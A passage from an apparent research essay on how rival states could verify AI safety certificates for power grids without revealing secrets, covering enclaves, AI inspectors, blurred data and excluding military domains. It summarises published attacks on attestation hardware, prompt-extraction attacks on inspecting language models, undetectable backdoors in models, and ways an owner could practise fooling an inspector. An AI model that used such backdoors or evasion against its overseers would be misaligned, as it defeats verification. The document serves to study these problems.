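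Attestation depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer. A manufacturer that secretly kept a copy of a chip's key could sign a false statement that a machine was running the agreed program, and its government might order it to do so. China and the United States would therefore each have reason to distrust attestations from the other's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could disclose their designs and let the other side check chips against them, but they list the untrusted supply chain among the severe, unsolved problems.

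Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's enclave and related security technologies in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A state using certificates to check world models would need only a few machines, which it could afford to replace. It might have to replace them even if no flaw were found, because a treaty can outlast a product. Intel is phasing out SGX, one of its enclave technologies, in favour of a newer one called TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

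The states could also avoid relying on a single manufacturer. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose splitting a secret among enclaves from several providers, so that at least $k$ of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each provider's breach has a probability $p$ of being detected, and detection costs each colluder a penalty $C$. The providers have no incentive to steal a secret worth $\omega$ if

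$$\omega \le k \cdot \frac{1-(1-p)^k}{(1-p)^k} \cdot C.$$

If $p$ is 50% and the penalty is $1 billion, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $1 billion, while three can hold one worth up to $21 billion. But the formula holds only if the providers are independent and the penalty deters them. Three American companies under orders from the same government would count as one provider, and the government could cover their losses. The states could add Chinese and European providers. Even then, checking the world model would mean bringing the shares together in one enclave or using secure multi-party computation, which is slower.

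### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, researchers revealed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to record the traffic. SecurityWeek reports that the device costs less than $1,000. The researchers said that in some cases they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack also defeated attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

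*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and even cheaper device, built from parts costing $159. The device makes the memory discard some of the processor's writes, so the processor later reads old data that the attacker prepared. On machines with Intel's TDX, the attacker can use this to replace the hash of a rogue program with that of a trusted one, and the processor then signs a false attestation. Installing the device takes minutes, and the rest of the attack needs only software. The paper lists dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get access to the machine.

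Other attacks need no extra hardware. *Mior* (2026) shows how malicious software that manages an AMD server can read and alter protected memory or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected programs on AMD processors using traces left in the cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret seed from which an earlier generation of AMD processors derives its attestation keys. Anyone with that seed could sign false attestations in the processor's name.

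A genuine attestation can also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on an attack in which a user verifies a real enclave but then connects to a compromised computer. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

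Most of these attacks require control of the server, so they are less of a concern for cloud customers than for rival states, one of which would probably host it. If the enclave is in the owner's country, the owner could forge a passing result for an unsafe policy, and if it is in the rival's country, the rival could read the world model. A neutral host country could do both, and either state might try to bribe its technicians.

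### A room that both states guard

Baker and colleagues propose a different arrangement, which they call a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The prover controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. It can block radio signals with a metal enclosure, supervise the operators, check what appears on their screens and search them for storage devices when they leave.

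For a grid certificate, the rival would bring its own computer, so it wouldn't have to trust a chip that the owner made. The owner would load the world model onto that computer, the owner's guards would let out only one word, pass or fail, and the owner could destroy the computer afterwards. The owner wouldn't have to trust the rival's chip to keep a secret, because the chip would have no way to send it anywhere.

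Both states would still depend on people. The rival could try to bribe the owner's guards, but it could already try to bribe the staff of the owner's grid control room, who have access to the same secrets. A rogue program could also leak one bit of secret information through each verdict, for instance by reporting a pass only if the buried line runs north of the capital. The owner could guard against this by inspecting the program beforehand and rerunning it on a second machine, which should give the same answer.

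### AI systems as inspectors

An AI system could read the whole world model, look for omissions such as the floods, report one agreed answer and then be erased. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for such a system. It must be *stateless*, meaning it keeps nothing between uses. The parties must control and be able to verify what information goes in and comes out. The system must also be capable of the task and trustworthy.

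In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. The two agree on an AI model, the exact wording of its instructions and the only permitted answers, "YES" and "NO". The AI then examines the company's code and database. Two states could likewise use an AI to check whether a world model omits any hazard that might push the risk of a blackout above 1%.

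Shumailov and colleagues also imagine hardware built for this purpose. The parties could X-ray a chip containing the AI model and compare the image with the chip's blueprints, place it in a metal enclosure that blocks signals, and cut the power after each use to clear its memory. The owner might find this more convincing than a promise to delete files, and a human inspector cannot offer a comparable assurance.

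The guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography because nobody can prove that the AI will give the right answer. In January 2025, the team asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, to check solutions to the colouring puzzle described earlier. It was right in only 35% of cases, though it was better at writing code to check them. Today's models are far more capable, but it still makes sense to leave the certificate to an ordinary program and use the AI only for questions of judgement.

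An AI can also leak what it reads. Duddu and He put small language models in an enclave and attacked them with questions designed to extract secrets. Without further protection, the attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time. They then trained the models to resist and had a second AI review the answers and rewrite any that revealed secrets. After that, secrets appeared in at most 5% of answers on average. These defences depended on a list of what was secret, which would be hard to write for a grid, where almost any detail might be a clue. The prototype also relies on everyone trusting the chip's maker, and it does not address attacks through indirect traces such as power use.

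A one-word answer avoids most of this leakage, but it doesn't help engineers fix a policy that fails. The states could allow eight possible answers, such as "floods" or "sabotage", and each answer would then reveal up to three bits. Or the AI could revise the policy until it passed in both states' models and release only the result. The revised policy might contain information from both models, so each state would want to examine it before the other received a copy.

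### Who has to trust the AI

Both states have to trust the inspecting AI. The owner needs to know that it won't leak the world model, and the rival needs to know that it will notice if the model is bad. Holding the inspection in a room that both states guard addresses most of the owner's worry. The rival's worry is harder to address, because whoever trained the AI could have taught it to overlook certain dangers.

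To test the AI, the two states could each plant errors in sample world models and see whether it finds them. If it caught all of 300 planted errors, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors of that kind. But a deliberate flaw in the AI might appear only on inputs unlike the test cases. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a hidden trigger that no efficient test of a model's answers will find.

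The states could instead build the inspector together. Scher and Thiergart suggest a jointly built "evaluations bot" that would work with sensitive data and output only a harmless final result. In 2024 they thought building it might take one to four years. They warned that it would have to resist manipulation much better than the models of the time, and that a system capable enough for some of the work might not be trustworthy. Alternatively, each state could bring its own AI, and the states would accept a world model only if both AIs approved it. The rival could then rely on its own inspector, much as it can rely on its own private model.

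Each state will want to examine the inspecting AI's weights, but an owner with a copy can practise on it until it finds a description of a dangerous grid that the AI will accept. To prevent this, the rival could keep a set of inspectors secret and choose one at random after the owner has committed to its world model. The owner would then have to admit an AI it hadn't examined, which is tolerable only if the room and the one-word answer stop the AI from passing secrets to the rival.

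An inventor must describe an idea to sell it, but the buyer may then take it without paying. Stephenson and colleagues address this problem by having AI agents negotiate inside an enclave. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the buyer's agent assesses it. If they agree on a price, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything. Two states' agents could discuss a world model in the same way and release only their agreement on a policy.

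Such an agent has to determine when it is safe to talk, but language models can't detect where they are running. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play an inventor's agent in 2,000 simulated conversations and scored how much each disclosed, from 0 to 1.

| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
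| It is in an enclave, and attestation succeeded | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, but attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when attestation failed. But an unsupported claim made them disclose more on average, and three of the ten disclosed less after a successful attestation than after the claim alone. A state should therefore not leave this decision to its agent. Ordinary software could verify the room and the enclave before giving the agent the secrets.

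### How each intermediary could fail

| Intermediary | What it sees | Who could betray it | How the betrayal might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectors | Whatever they read, which they remember afterwards | An inspector, the agency's staff or a government that supplies equipment | Defectors, journalists or counter-intelligence, perhaps years later |
| Secure enclave | The whole model while the program runs | The chip's maker, its government or the state that hosts the machine | A search of the machine for added devices; a forged attestation looks genuine |
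| AI inspector | The whole model until its memory is erased | Its developers, an owner that has learned to fool it or whoever controls its hardware | Planted errors, or a second AI that disagrees |

A false verdict and a leak are hard to notice for different reasons. An intermediary might wrongly pass a grid that has no backup. At a yearly risk of 2%, a long blackout comes only once in 50 years on average, so experience won't correct the mistake in time. The rival can repeat the check with other experts or another AI if the owner has committed to its world model and still has the same file. But repeating the check won't reveal whether a secret has leaked. The owner may learn of a leak only when the rival uses the secret, and by then the owner can't take it back.

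This difference favours letting the owner control what leaves the room and the rival control the computer. The owner can then prevent leaks directly, and the rival can repeat any check it doubts. If an AI did the inspection, no person would learn the other side's secrets. The AI's judgement would remain the least tested part of the arrangement, because no two states have yet relied on an AI system to inspect anything for both of them.

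## Sharing averages, ranges and blurred data

The owner of a world model can give the rival a less detailed version to read directly, instead of having an intermediary read the full one. *Coarse-graining* means replacing exact data with averages, ranges, noisy values or lower-resolution data. The owner can blur only the parameters and the current state and leave the general laws intact, so the rival's engineers could still notice that a grid model ignores floods. It is difficult to remove detail without also removing the guarantee.

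### Ranges that contain the truth

As with sound abstraction, a guarantee survives coarse-graining if the coarse model allows everything that the true model allows. If the coarse model $\hat m$ has the same states as the true model $m$, the set of distributions it returns must always contain the true set:

$$m(s,a) \subseteq \hat m(s,a) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Extra possibilities can only make the worst result worse, so a policy that passes in $\hat m$ also passes in $m$.

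In the grid example, the owner has a buried line and the AI fails to contain 2% of faults. The owner could publish any of the following claims, all of which are true:

| Claim about the AI's failure rate | Worst yearly risk of a long blackout | Result at the 1% limit | Backups the claim allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2% | 0.2% | Pass | Buried line |
| At most 3% | 0.3% | Pass | Buried line |
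| At most 8% | 0.8% | Pass | Buried line, battery store, mobile generators |
| At most 20% | 2% | Fail | All four cases, including no backup |

A claim of "at most 8%" hides the backup just as well as the earlier claim of "at most 10%" did, and it leaves some room for error. The policy would still meet the limit if the yearly chance of a fault were 12.5% instead of 10%.

The rival can learn from which claim the owner chooses to publish. If owners with better backups published tighter bounds, the rival could work out the backup from the bound. The owner should choose the bound using only public facts, such as the 1% limit and the list of possible backups, and publish the same bound whichever of the three backups it has.

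### Averages and random noise

An average may hide an unsafe case. Suppose a power line carries 70 megawatts on average and overheats above 100. A policy that lets the load reach 120 megawatts on winter evenings could pass a check against a model that contained only the average. Publishing an upper limit on the load would preserve the guarantee. An average is enough only when the specification concerns an average, as the yearly blackout limit does.

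Random noise is riskier because it can make a grid look safer than it is. Suppose the owner adds a random error, equally likely to be positive or negative, to the failure rate before publishing it. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, a common choice for this purpose, and average five percentage points in size, a grid with no backup would appear to meet the limit about 7% of the time. A grid with mobile generators, which does meet the limit, would appear to break it about a third of the time. Allowing only upward errors would prevent false passes, but some published figures would reveal which backup the grid has. For instance, a figure of 3% would rule out everything except the buried line.

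### The Arctic atlases

In the 1990s the United States and Russia pooled coarse data about the Arctic Ocean, where their navies had prepared to fight. Both had studied the ocean throughout the Cold War, mainly to combat each other's submarines, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. Seawater's temperature and salinity affect how sound travels through it, and so how far away a submarine can be heard. Ice thickness affects where a submarine can surface.

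Al Gore began working on the release of the American records in 1990, when he was a senator. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a team of American scientists had examined the classified files by the time he became vice president in January 1993, but Gore said American data alone were not enough to understand the Arctic. He and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, then led months of negotiations over sharing both countries' data. NSIDC's *Environmental Working Group Arctic Atlases (EWG)*, a history by the American data centre that archives the results, records that the two governments set up a joint working group in June 1995 and began compiling the Arctic data in January 1996.

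The first volume, on the ocean in winter, came out on CD-ROM in January 1997. It was based on more than 1.3 million temperature and salinity measurements from drifting ice stations, icebreakers and aircraft. According to NSIDC's *Environmental Working Group Joint U.S.-Russian Atlas of the Arctic Ocean, Version 1*, the main products were gridded averages for each decade from the 1950s to the 1980s, along with profiles and cross-sections of the water. The atlas did not include the original measurements, which are still unavailable. The Christian Science Monitor's *Post-Cold-War Partners* reported that MEDEA, a group of American scientists with security clearances, "sanitized" the American data before it was combined with the Russian data, to conceal how intelligence agencies had collected it. Even in this form, the atlas more than doubled the public record of the Arctic Ocean.

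A later atlas of sea ice drew on satellite images, ice surveys and measurements that American submarines had made between 1977 and 1993. According to NSIDC's *Environmental Working Group Joint U.S.-Russian Arctic Sea Ice Atlas, Version 1*, the submarine measurements had gone into a previously classified climatology, a description of typical ice conditions over many years.

The US Navy also released some of the submarine measurements themselves, under tighter rules. The National Science Foundation announced the first release in *Newly Declassified Submarine Data Will Help Study of Arctic Ice* (1998). The data came from a single crossing of the Arctic in April 1992, and data from about 20 more voyages were to follow. The Navy agreed to declassify only measurements from the "Gore Box", an area roughly between Alaska and the North Pole. It also required positions to be rounded to the nearest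 five minutes of latitude and longitude, and dates to the nearest third of a month.

Five minutes of latitude is about nine kilometres, so the files still show roughly where a submarine went. The rounded dates hide much more. At 10 knots, a submarine could travel some 4,400 kilometres in ten days, so a reader can't tell where it was on any particular day. Scientists lost little, because they study ice thickness over seasons and decades.

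### An average ocean and a working grid

Some features of the Arctic exchange would be hard to reproduce with a power grid. Neither country owned the ocean, knowing its average temperature did not help either one shut down anything in the other, and each already had extensive measurements of its own. A buried power line runs through one state's territory, and the rival may know nothing about its route.

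The Arctic records were also easier to share because they were old. Robert Bindschadler, a NASA scientist quoted by New Security Beat, observed that intelligence data is most useful immediately, whereas much scientific data becomes more valuable over time. Waiting made the records less sensitive without reducing their value to climate researchers. A grid certificate requires current information about the grid, or at least bounds that still hold, so the owner can't wait until its secrets are out of date.

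Neither country relied on the atlas to protect itself from the other. A false measurement might have spoiled some research, but a false figure in a grid model could get an unsafe policy approved. Without the original measurements, it is also hard to check whether an average was calculated correctly. A grid owner could reduce this problem by making a cryptographic commitment to its detailed data and proving in zero knowledge that the published figures follow from them.

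The Arctic atlases are therefore a good precedent for sharing general laws and slowly changing background conditions, such as climate or the usual spread of a disease, but a much weaker one for sharing the parameters and current state of a grid.

### Differential privacy for power lines

Power grid researchers need realistic data, but grid operators are reluctant to publish it. *Differential Privacy for Power Grid Obfuscation* (Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck, 2019) presents a way to release a disguised version of a grid. The method hides the electrical properties of individual lines, such as conductance, which measures how easily current flows.

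*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about one item of data. Call two grids $D$ and $D'$ adjacent if they are identical except for one line's conductance, which differs by at most a chosen amount $\alpha$. A randomised procedure $A$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O].$$

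With $\epsilon = 1$, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely with one grid as with the other. Even an attacker who knew every other line would learn little about the exact conductance of the remaining line. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives more protection but requires more noise. The privacy losses from separate releases add up, so two releases with $\epsilon = 1$ together guarantee only $\epsilon = 2$.

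The method has three steps:

1. Add Laplace noise of scale $3\alpha/\epsilon$ to each line's conductance, and adjust its susceptance, a related property, in proportion.
2. Calculate a noisy average for each voltage level, so that the disguised high-voltage lines still resemble real ones.
3. Find the values closest to the noisy ones that let the grid meet demand within its operating limits, at a cost close to the real one.

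The last step is needed because adding noise alone often produces a grid that could not operate. On a test network with 39 *buses*, or junctions, none of 100 noisy versions worked when $\alpha$ was 0.01. After the last step, almost every version worked, with the operating cost constrained to within 1% of the real figure. This adjustment doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses only the noisy values and information that Fioretto and colleagues assume is public, such as the real operating cost.

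Fioretto and colleagues then simulated an attacker who disables the lines carrying the most power. An attacker with the real data could leave operators able to restore almost no power by disabling 5% of the lines in the 39-bus network, or 10% in a 118-bus network. An attacker using the disguised data did much less damage. As the noise increased, these attacks did little more damage than disabling lines at random.

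Much of this protection disappeared when the team required the disguised grid to behave like the real one at several levels of demand instead of just one. With seven or more levels, attackers using the disguised data chose, on average, up to 90% of the same lines as attackers using the real data. A safety certificate would need the model to be accurate under many conditions, so data disguised for that purpose would lose protection in the same way.

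The method also leaves the list of lines and the demand at each junction public. A buried line would therefore appear in the disguised grid, with only its electrical properties altered.

The certificate has to distinguish a grid with a backup from one without, and extending differential privacy to the backup itself would make the two hard to tell apart. Suppose the definition treated a grid with the buried line and a grid with no backup as adjacent, with $\epsilon = 1$. If the rival used the noisy data and accepted the grid with the buried line 95% of the time, it would have to accept the grid with no backup at least $0.95/e$, or about 35%, of the time. Noise is better suited to details that don't determine whether the policy is safe.

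### Simplified networks and simulated attacks

Engineers often simplify a power grid model by removing some of its junctions. *Kron reduction* replaces the removed junctions and their lines with direct links that have the same electrical effect on the junctions that remain. The method seems ideal for secrecy because it hides part of the network without changing how the rest behaves.

But a reader can sometimes reverse it. *Differentially Private Obfuscation of Power Grid Dynamics* (Wu and Dvorkin, 2026) shows this with a small network. Four junctions are each connected to a fifth by lines of strength 4, 10, 16 and 10. Removing the fifth junction replaces these lines with six direct links among the other four. Each link's strength is the product of its two junctions' original line strengths, divided by 40, the sum of all four. The link between the first two junctions therefore has strength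 $4\times10/40 = 1$.

A reader who knows the original layout can recover the original strengths from the six links. The first step is to combine the three links among junctions 1, 2 and 3:

$$y_1=\sqrt{\frac{k'_{12}\,k'_{13}}{k'_{23}}}=\sqrt{\frac{1\times 1.6}{4}}\approx 0.632.$$

Doing the same for the other junctions gives four numbers that add up to about 6.325. Multiplying $y_1$ by this total gives 4, the exact strength of the first line. When the reduction leaves fewer lines than the original network had, many different grids fit the result, and the reader needs more measurements to identify the real one.

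Wu and Dvorkin prevent exact recovery by adding noise, before the reduction, to line strengths and to two properties that determine how generators respond to disturbances. They then adjust the noisy model to match a public recording of the grid's frequency, like those investigators released after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. In a 30-bus test network with strong privacy ($\epsilon = 0.5$), the predicted frequency was off by about 0.012 hertz with noise alone and about 0.004 hertz after the adjustment. The adjusted model did worse on disturbances unlike the one in the recording.

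These are average errors, but a certificate needs a limit on the largest error. If someone could prove that the noisy released model was never wrong by more than 0.01 hertz, the states could narrow the permitted frequency range by 0.01 hertz at each end. Any policy that stayed within the narrower range in the model would then be guaranteed to stay within the original range in the real grid.

Making grid data private does not necessarily make the grid harder to attack. *Synthesizing Grid Data with Cyber Resilience and Privacy Guarantees* (Wu and Dvorkin, 2025) considers an attacker who falsifies demand readings while keeping their total unchanged, which leads operators to run the grid at a higher cost or overload its lines. In a five-bus network, changing the readings by up to 10% raised the cost from $88,200 to $100,000 with the real demand data. With differentially private data, the cost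 rose from $87,400 to $100,000, so the attack looked just as promising. In a 118-bus network, the private data weakened the attack somewhat, reducing the cost increase from 8% to 6%.

Wu and Dvorkin adjust the released data until an attacker appears to gain nothing from such an attack. Finding the worst possible attack at each stage would take too much computation, so they use a simpler upper bound on the damage. It assumes a different attack could strain each operating limit, although a real attacker would have to choose one attack for the whole grid. The bound can therefore overstate the damage but never understate it, which is the same principle as publishing "at most 8%".

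The adjusted data would be a poor basis for a certificate, though. The rival wants to know whether the AI can cope with the grid's real weaknesses, and the adjusted data omits one of them.

### How rivals agreed on a resolution

The Treaty on Open Skies is an example of former enemies negotiating how much detail to reveal. NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed it in March 1992, and it allowed them to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004), in *Open Skies*, explain that the aim was to let observers identify major weapons reliably without being able to analyse them in detail. The treaty therefore set a limit for each type of sensor:

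| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | What the images can show |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 30 centimetres | Whether a vehicle is a car, a truck or a tank |
| Infrared scanners | 50 centimetres | The heat of vehicles and factories, by day or night |
| Radar | 3 metres | Buildings, airports and ships, but not reliably individual vehicles |

The Soviet Union had at first offered only cameras and radar, with the radar limited to 10 metres. It also wanted to close some areas to observers for national security reasons, but the other countries refused.

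Negotiators of the Treaty on Open Skies agreed on a resolution limit, but by the signing they had not agreed on how to check that a camera complied. The treaty defined resolution as the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground appear separate. A commission took over and adopted a different definition later that year. The new definition allowed cameras to resolve only about 60 centimetres by the traditional measure. Engineers then had to achieve exactly the permitted resolution in changing weather and flight conditions. The US Air Force paper *When better resolution is not good the treaty on open skies* describes this problem.

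The Soviet military feared that foreign aircraft would carry hidden sensors, so the treaty let the observed country supply the aircraft. The treaty also banned transmitting images during a flight. The observers waited at least a day to receive them, so the images were less useful for an immediate attack.

Two states that shared a grid model would need similarly exact rules. They might agree to report backup capacity by region instead of by substation, and to round it down to the nearest 50 megawatts. Open Skies observers collected their own images, so they knew that even a blurred picture showed a real place. But a rival that receives a blurred world model has to trust the owner that the data are real, unless inspectors or sensors provide further evidence.

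An agreed resolution can also become outdated. In 2004, according to Dunay and colleagues, the best commercial satellites could resolve no better than 60 centimetres. By 2017 commercial images were more detailed than the treaty's 30-centimetre limit allowed, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) notes. The limit therefore no longer hid much that a rival couldn't buy.

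The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia appeared to be using the images to help target critical infrastructure in America and Europe with precision weapons. The accusation came from a government that wanted to leave, but it points to a weakness of setting one resolution limit for everything. A 30-centimetre image may be too coarse for studying a tank's equipment but sharp enough to locate a transformer.

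### When safety depends on the detail

Coarse-graining can't help when the proof needs the detail that the owner wants to hide. Suppose two towns each need 50 megawatts of backup during a fault, and each has exactly that much. If the owner publishes only the total of 100 megawatts, the coarse model has to include the case where one town has all of it. The policy then fails verification, although the real grid is safe. For the policy to pass, the owner has to reveal that each town has at least 50 megawatts, which helps an attacker decide where to strike.

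Small losses of precision can also accumulate. If a calculation multiplies 20 secret quantities and the owner rounds each one up by 10%, the result is $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7, times too high. A true risk of 0.2% then looks like 1.3%, and the policy fails. The owner could share more precise values for the quantities that most affect safety, but those are probably also the most useful to an attacker.

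Coarse data can also fail to protect secrets if the rival restores the detail from other information, as with the layout of the five-junction network. Sometimes the owner's own updates reveal the detail. If a region's published backup falls from 500 to 420 megawatts while the buried line is under repair, the rival can infer that the line supplies 80 megawatts. The owner could avoid this by stating once, for the whole year, that the region always has at least 420 megawatts. The policy would then have to be safe with only 420 megawatts of backup, even when the line was working.

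## Leaving military and infrastructure domains out

A rival that reads a blurred world model still learns which systems exist and roughly how large they are. *Exclusion* hides more by leaving a whole domain, such as military forces, out of the shared model. The guarantee then depends on how the proof treats anything that passes between the excluded domain and the modeled ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require every part of a world model to be equally rigorous. One system can combine a strict model of its own engineering with a much weaker model of the society around it. An excluded domain is the weakest case, since the model contains nothing about what happens inside it.

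In the grid example, suppose the backup belongs to the army and the two states have agreed to leave their armed forces out of the shared model. The verifier then has a model of the civilian grid with a gap where the backup should be.

### Assuming the worst

The verifier can treat the excluded domain as a Knightian unknown, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to what the army might do and requires the policy to meet the limit in every case. This is sound as long as the army's real behaviour is among the possibilities the verifier considers. But in the example with four kinds of backup, the policy still fails, because a grid with no backup has a yearly risk of 2%, which is above the limit.

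Even that result relies on a short list of possibilities. An army base might also draw extra power in the middle of a fault, and if it could draw an unlimited amount, no policy would pass. Physical limits at the boundary help. If the base's only connection has a circuit breaker that trips at 40 megawatts, the base can't draw more than that, whatever it contains. A grid with 40 megawatts to spare could then pass, and the rival would learn only the breaker's rating, but the owner would have to keep that capacity in reserve to protect the secret.

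Assuming the worst about an excluded domain fails when the harm itself would happen inside that domain. Suppose the specification forbids an accidental missile launch, and the model leaves out the missile force. In the worst case, any flicker in the power supply triggers a launch, so no policy for running the grid can meet the specification.

### Promises at the boundary

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a way of verifying a system part by part. Each part has a contract, which states what the part will do if its surroundings behave as assumed. Engineers check each part against its contract, then check that the other parts guarantee whatever that contract assumes.

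Let $M_1$ be the civilian grid with its AI, $M_2$ the army's backup, $G$ the 1% limit on blackouts and $A$ a promise about what the army supplies. The rule is

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle G\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle G\rangle}.$$

If the grid meets the limit whenever the army keeps its promise, and the army always keeps its promise, then the two together meet the limit.

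The army might promise that when a fault occurs, it will supply 50 megawatts within five minutes at least 90% of the time. Suppose any of the three kinds of backup could do this, and that the AI fails to contain at most 8% of faults when the power arrives and 20% when it doesn't. The yearly chance of a long blackout is then at most

$$0.10 \times (0.9 \times 0.08 + 0.1 \times 0.20) = 0.0092,$$

or 0.92%, and the policy passes. It would still pass if the army promised only 84%.

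The promise has to cover what happens during a fault, because the flood that causes the fault might also disable the backup. Like a published range, the promise hides the type of backup. The army can also replace the buried line with batteries without telling anyone or invalidating the certificate.

Promises can depend on each other in a circle. The army's generators may need diesel from civilian pumps, which need power from the grid. If the army promises power only while the pumps work, and the grid operator promises to run the pumps only while the army supplies power, a total blackout breaks neither promise. Engineers solve this by ordering the promises in time. Each side promises the next hour's supply if the other has kept its promise so far, and someone shows that the first hour is safe, perhaps because the generators start with full tanks. The safety of each later hour then follows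 from the hour before.

The army's promise to supply 50 megawatts also needs outside verification, because the army can check it in a private model but the rival has only the army's word. A meter at the connection would record whether the power arrived without revealing its source. But with one fault every ten years on average, a meter alone could take decades to expose a false promise, so the rival would also need drills at short notice or an intermediary who could visit the base.

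### Forbidding the AI to affect the domain

The states could instead add a rule to the specification forbidding the AI from affecting the excluded domain. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar rule for models based on physics, under which the AI must not push the system into conditions where today's theories may be inaccurate.

The states would first have to define "affect". Ammann mentions specifications that compare an outcome with what would happen if the AI did nothing. This is a poor standard for a grid controller, because doing nothing during a fault might leave the whole region without power, including the base. A ban on any effect would be impossible to meet, since power flows along every available path and switching one line slightly changes the voltage at every nearby site. The states would need a tolerance, for example that the base's voltage stays within 5% of normal and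 that no interruption lasts more than ten seconds. To prove that the AI stays within this tolerance, the model has to include the connection to the base, but not the base itself.

Armed forces share much more than power with civilians:

| Shared system | What a civilian AI might do | Possible military effect |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Cut off a district to contain a fault | A command post has to run on batteries |
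| Fuel | Send a pipeline's next delivery to a city | An air base runs short |
| Communications | Reroute traffic round a damaged cable | Warning data arrives late |
| Transport | Close a railway bridge for repairs | Heavy vehicles can't reach the border |

Ammann lists energy, transport, telecommunications and supply chains among the possible applications of certified AI, so a boundary problem could arise in each. Military dependence on these systems can be very strong. In *More Fight – Less Fuel* (2008), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that American military installations were almost completely dependent on the commercial power grid.

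Some shared systems matter less than they seem to. *Assessing flood-conditioned power dependency of urban rail transit* (2026) modelled surface-water floods on 16 lines of London's rail network and found that flooded substations caused very little disruption, even in the most severe flood it examined. A similar result for a military base would justify drawing a boundary there, but getting that result requires data from both sides of the boundary. The paper notes that detailed data on which assets depend on which is often too scarce or too sensitive to get.

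A state could also separate its bases from civilian infrastructure by giving them their own power stations, fuel stores and cables. That would be expensive, but it would make the bases harder to attack.

### Whether a certificate is worth having without the military

Supporters of exclusion argue that no government would hand over a working model of its own forces to get a certificate for a power grid, because the model would help a rival defeat those forces. A treaty that demanded such a model would probably fail or produce a false one. Supporters also consider an admitted gap safer than a false model, because the verifier knows where the gap is.

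States have disclosed military information to rivals when they got the same in return. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their strategic missiles and bombers, and Open Skies let former enemies photograph each other's weapons. But such data and photographs reveal much less than a model that predicts the effects of an attack. The treaties are therefore good precedents for a few promises at the boundary of the excluded domains, but not for sharing a model of the forces themselves.

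The opposing view is that exclusion defeats the purpose of certification, because the worst harms lie in the excluded domains. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm, for example, would start in systems the model leaves out. Exclusion also creates a loophole, since a state could avoid certification by moving a dangerous AI system into its armed forces or just labeling it military.

Certificates can still prevent some grave harms that begin in civilian life, such as the release of a pathogen from a DNA synthesiser. Rivals can also reduce military risks without a shared model. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. The states could narrow the loophole by requiring a certificate for any AI system that can affect civilian infrastructure, whoever operates it.

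This is a good defence of leaving out military and infrastructure domains for civilian controllers with few military connections. It doesn't help with an AI system that commands weapons, or with the top-level policy of the Open Agency Architecture.

### A radar on the civilian grid

Suppose an AI runs a state's civilian grid, which also powers an air-defence radar. The AI sometimes cuts off whole districts to stop a fault from spreading. The state and its rival both want the radar to keep working, because if it stopped during a crisis, the state's officers might think an attack had begun and retaliate. The two states have agreed that the chance of the grid causing a radar outage must not exceed 0.1% a year.

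A fault has a 10% chance of happening each year, and the AI cuts off the radar's district in 30% of faults, so the radar has a 3% chance each year of losing outside power. If the model excludes the radar, the worst case is that the radar has no batteries, and the risk is then 30 times the limit.

A promise gives a better result. The air force promises that, at least 99% of the time, the radar can run for four hours on its own supply. The certificate shows that the AI restores power to the district within four hours at least 98% of the time. The risk is then at most

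$$0.03 \times (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.0009,$$

or 0.09%, which is just within the limit.

The states could also forbid the AI to cut off the radar's district. But if the model protected only one district, the rival would know where to look. The owner could hide the radar's district by also protecting 50 others that contain hospitals, but the AI would then have fewer districts to cut off. If this raised the AI's failure rate from 8% to 11%, the yearly risk of a long blackout would be 1.1%, above the 1% limit.

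The example largely supports exclusion, since the proof needs only one promise about the radar. The rival probably already knows the radar's location from its signals, though it does learn that an attacker might have to cut the district's power for more than four hours. But the certificate covers only the power supply. It doesn't cover whether officers facing a blank screen would retaliate, and an AI system that advised them would have no certificate.

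### The mosaic effect

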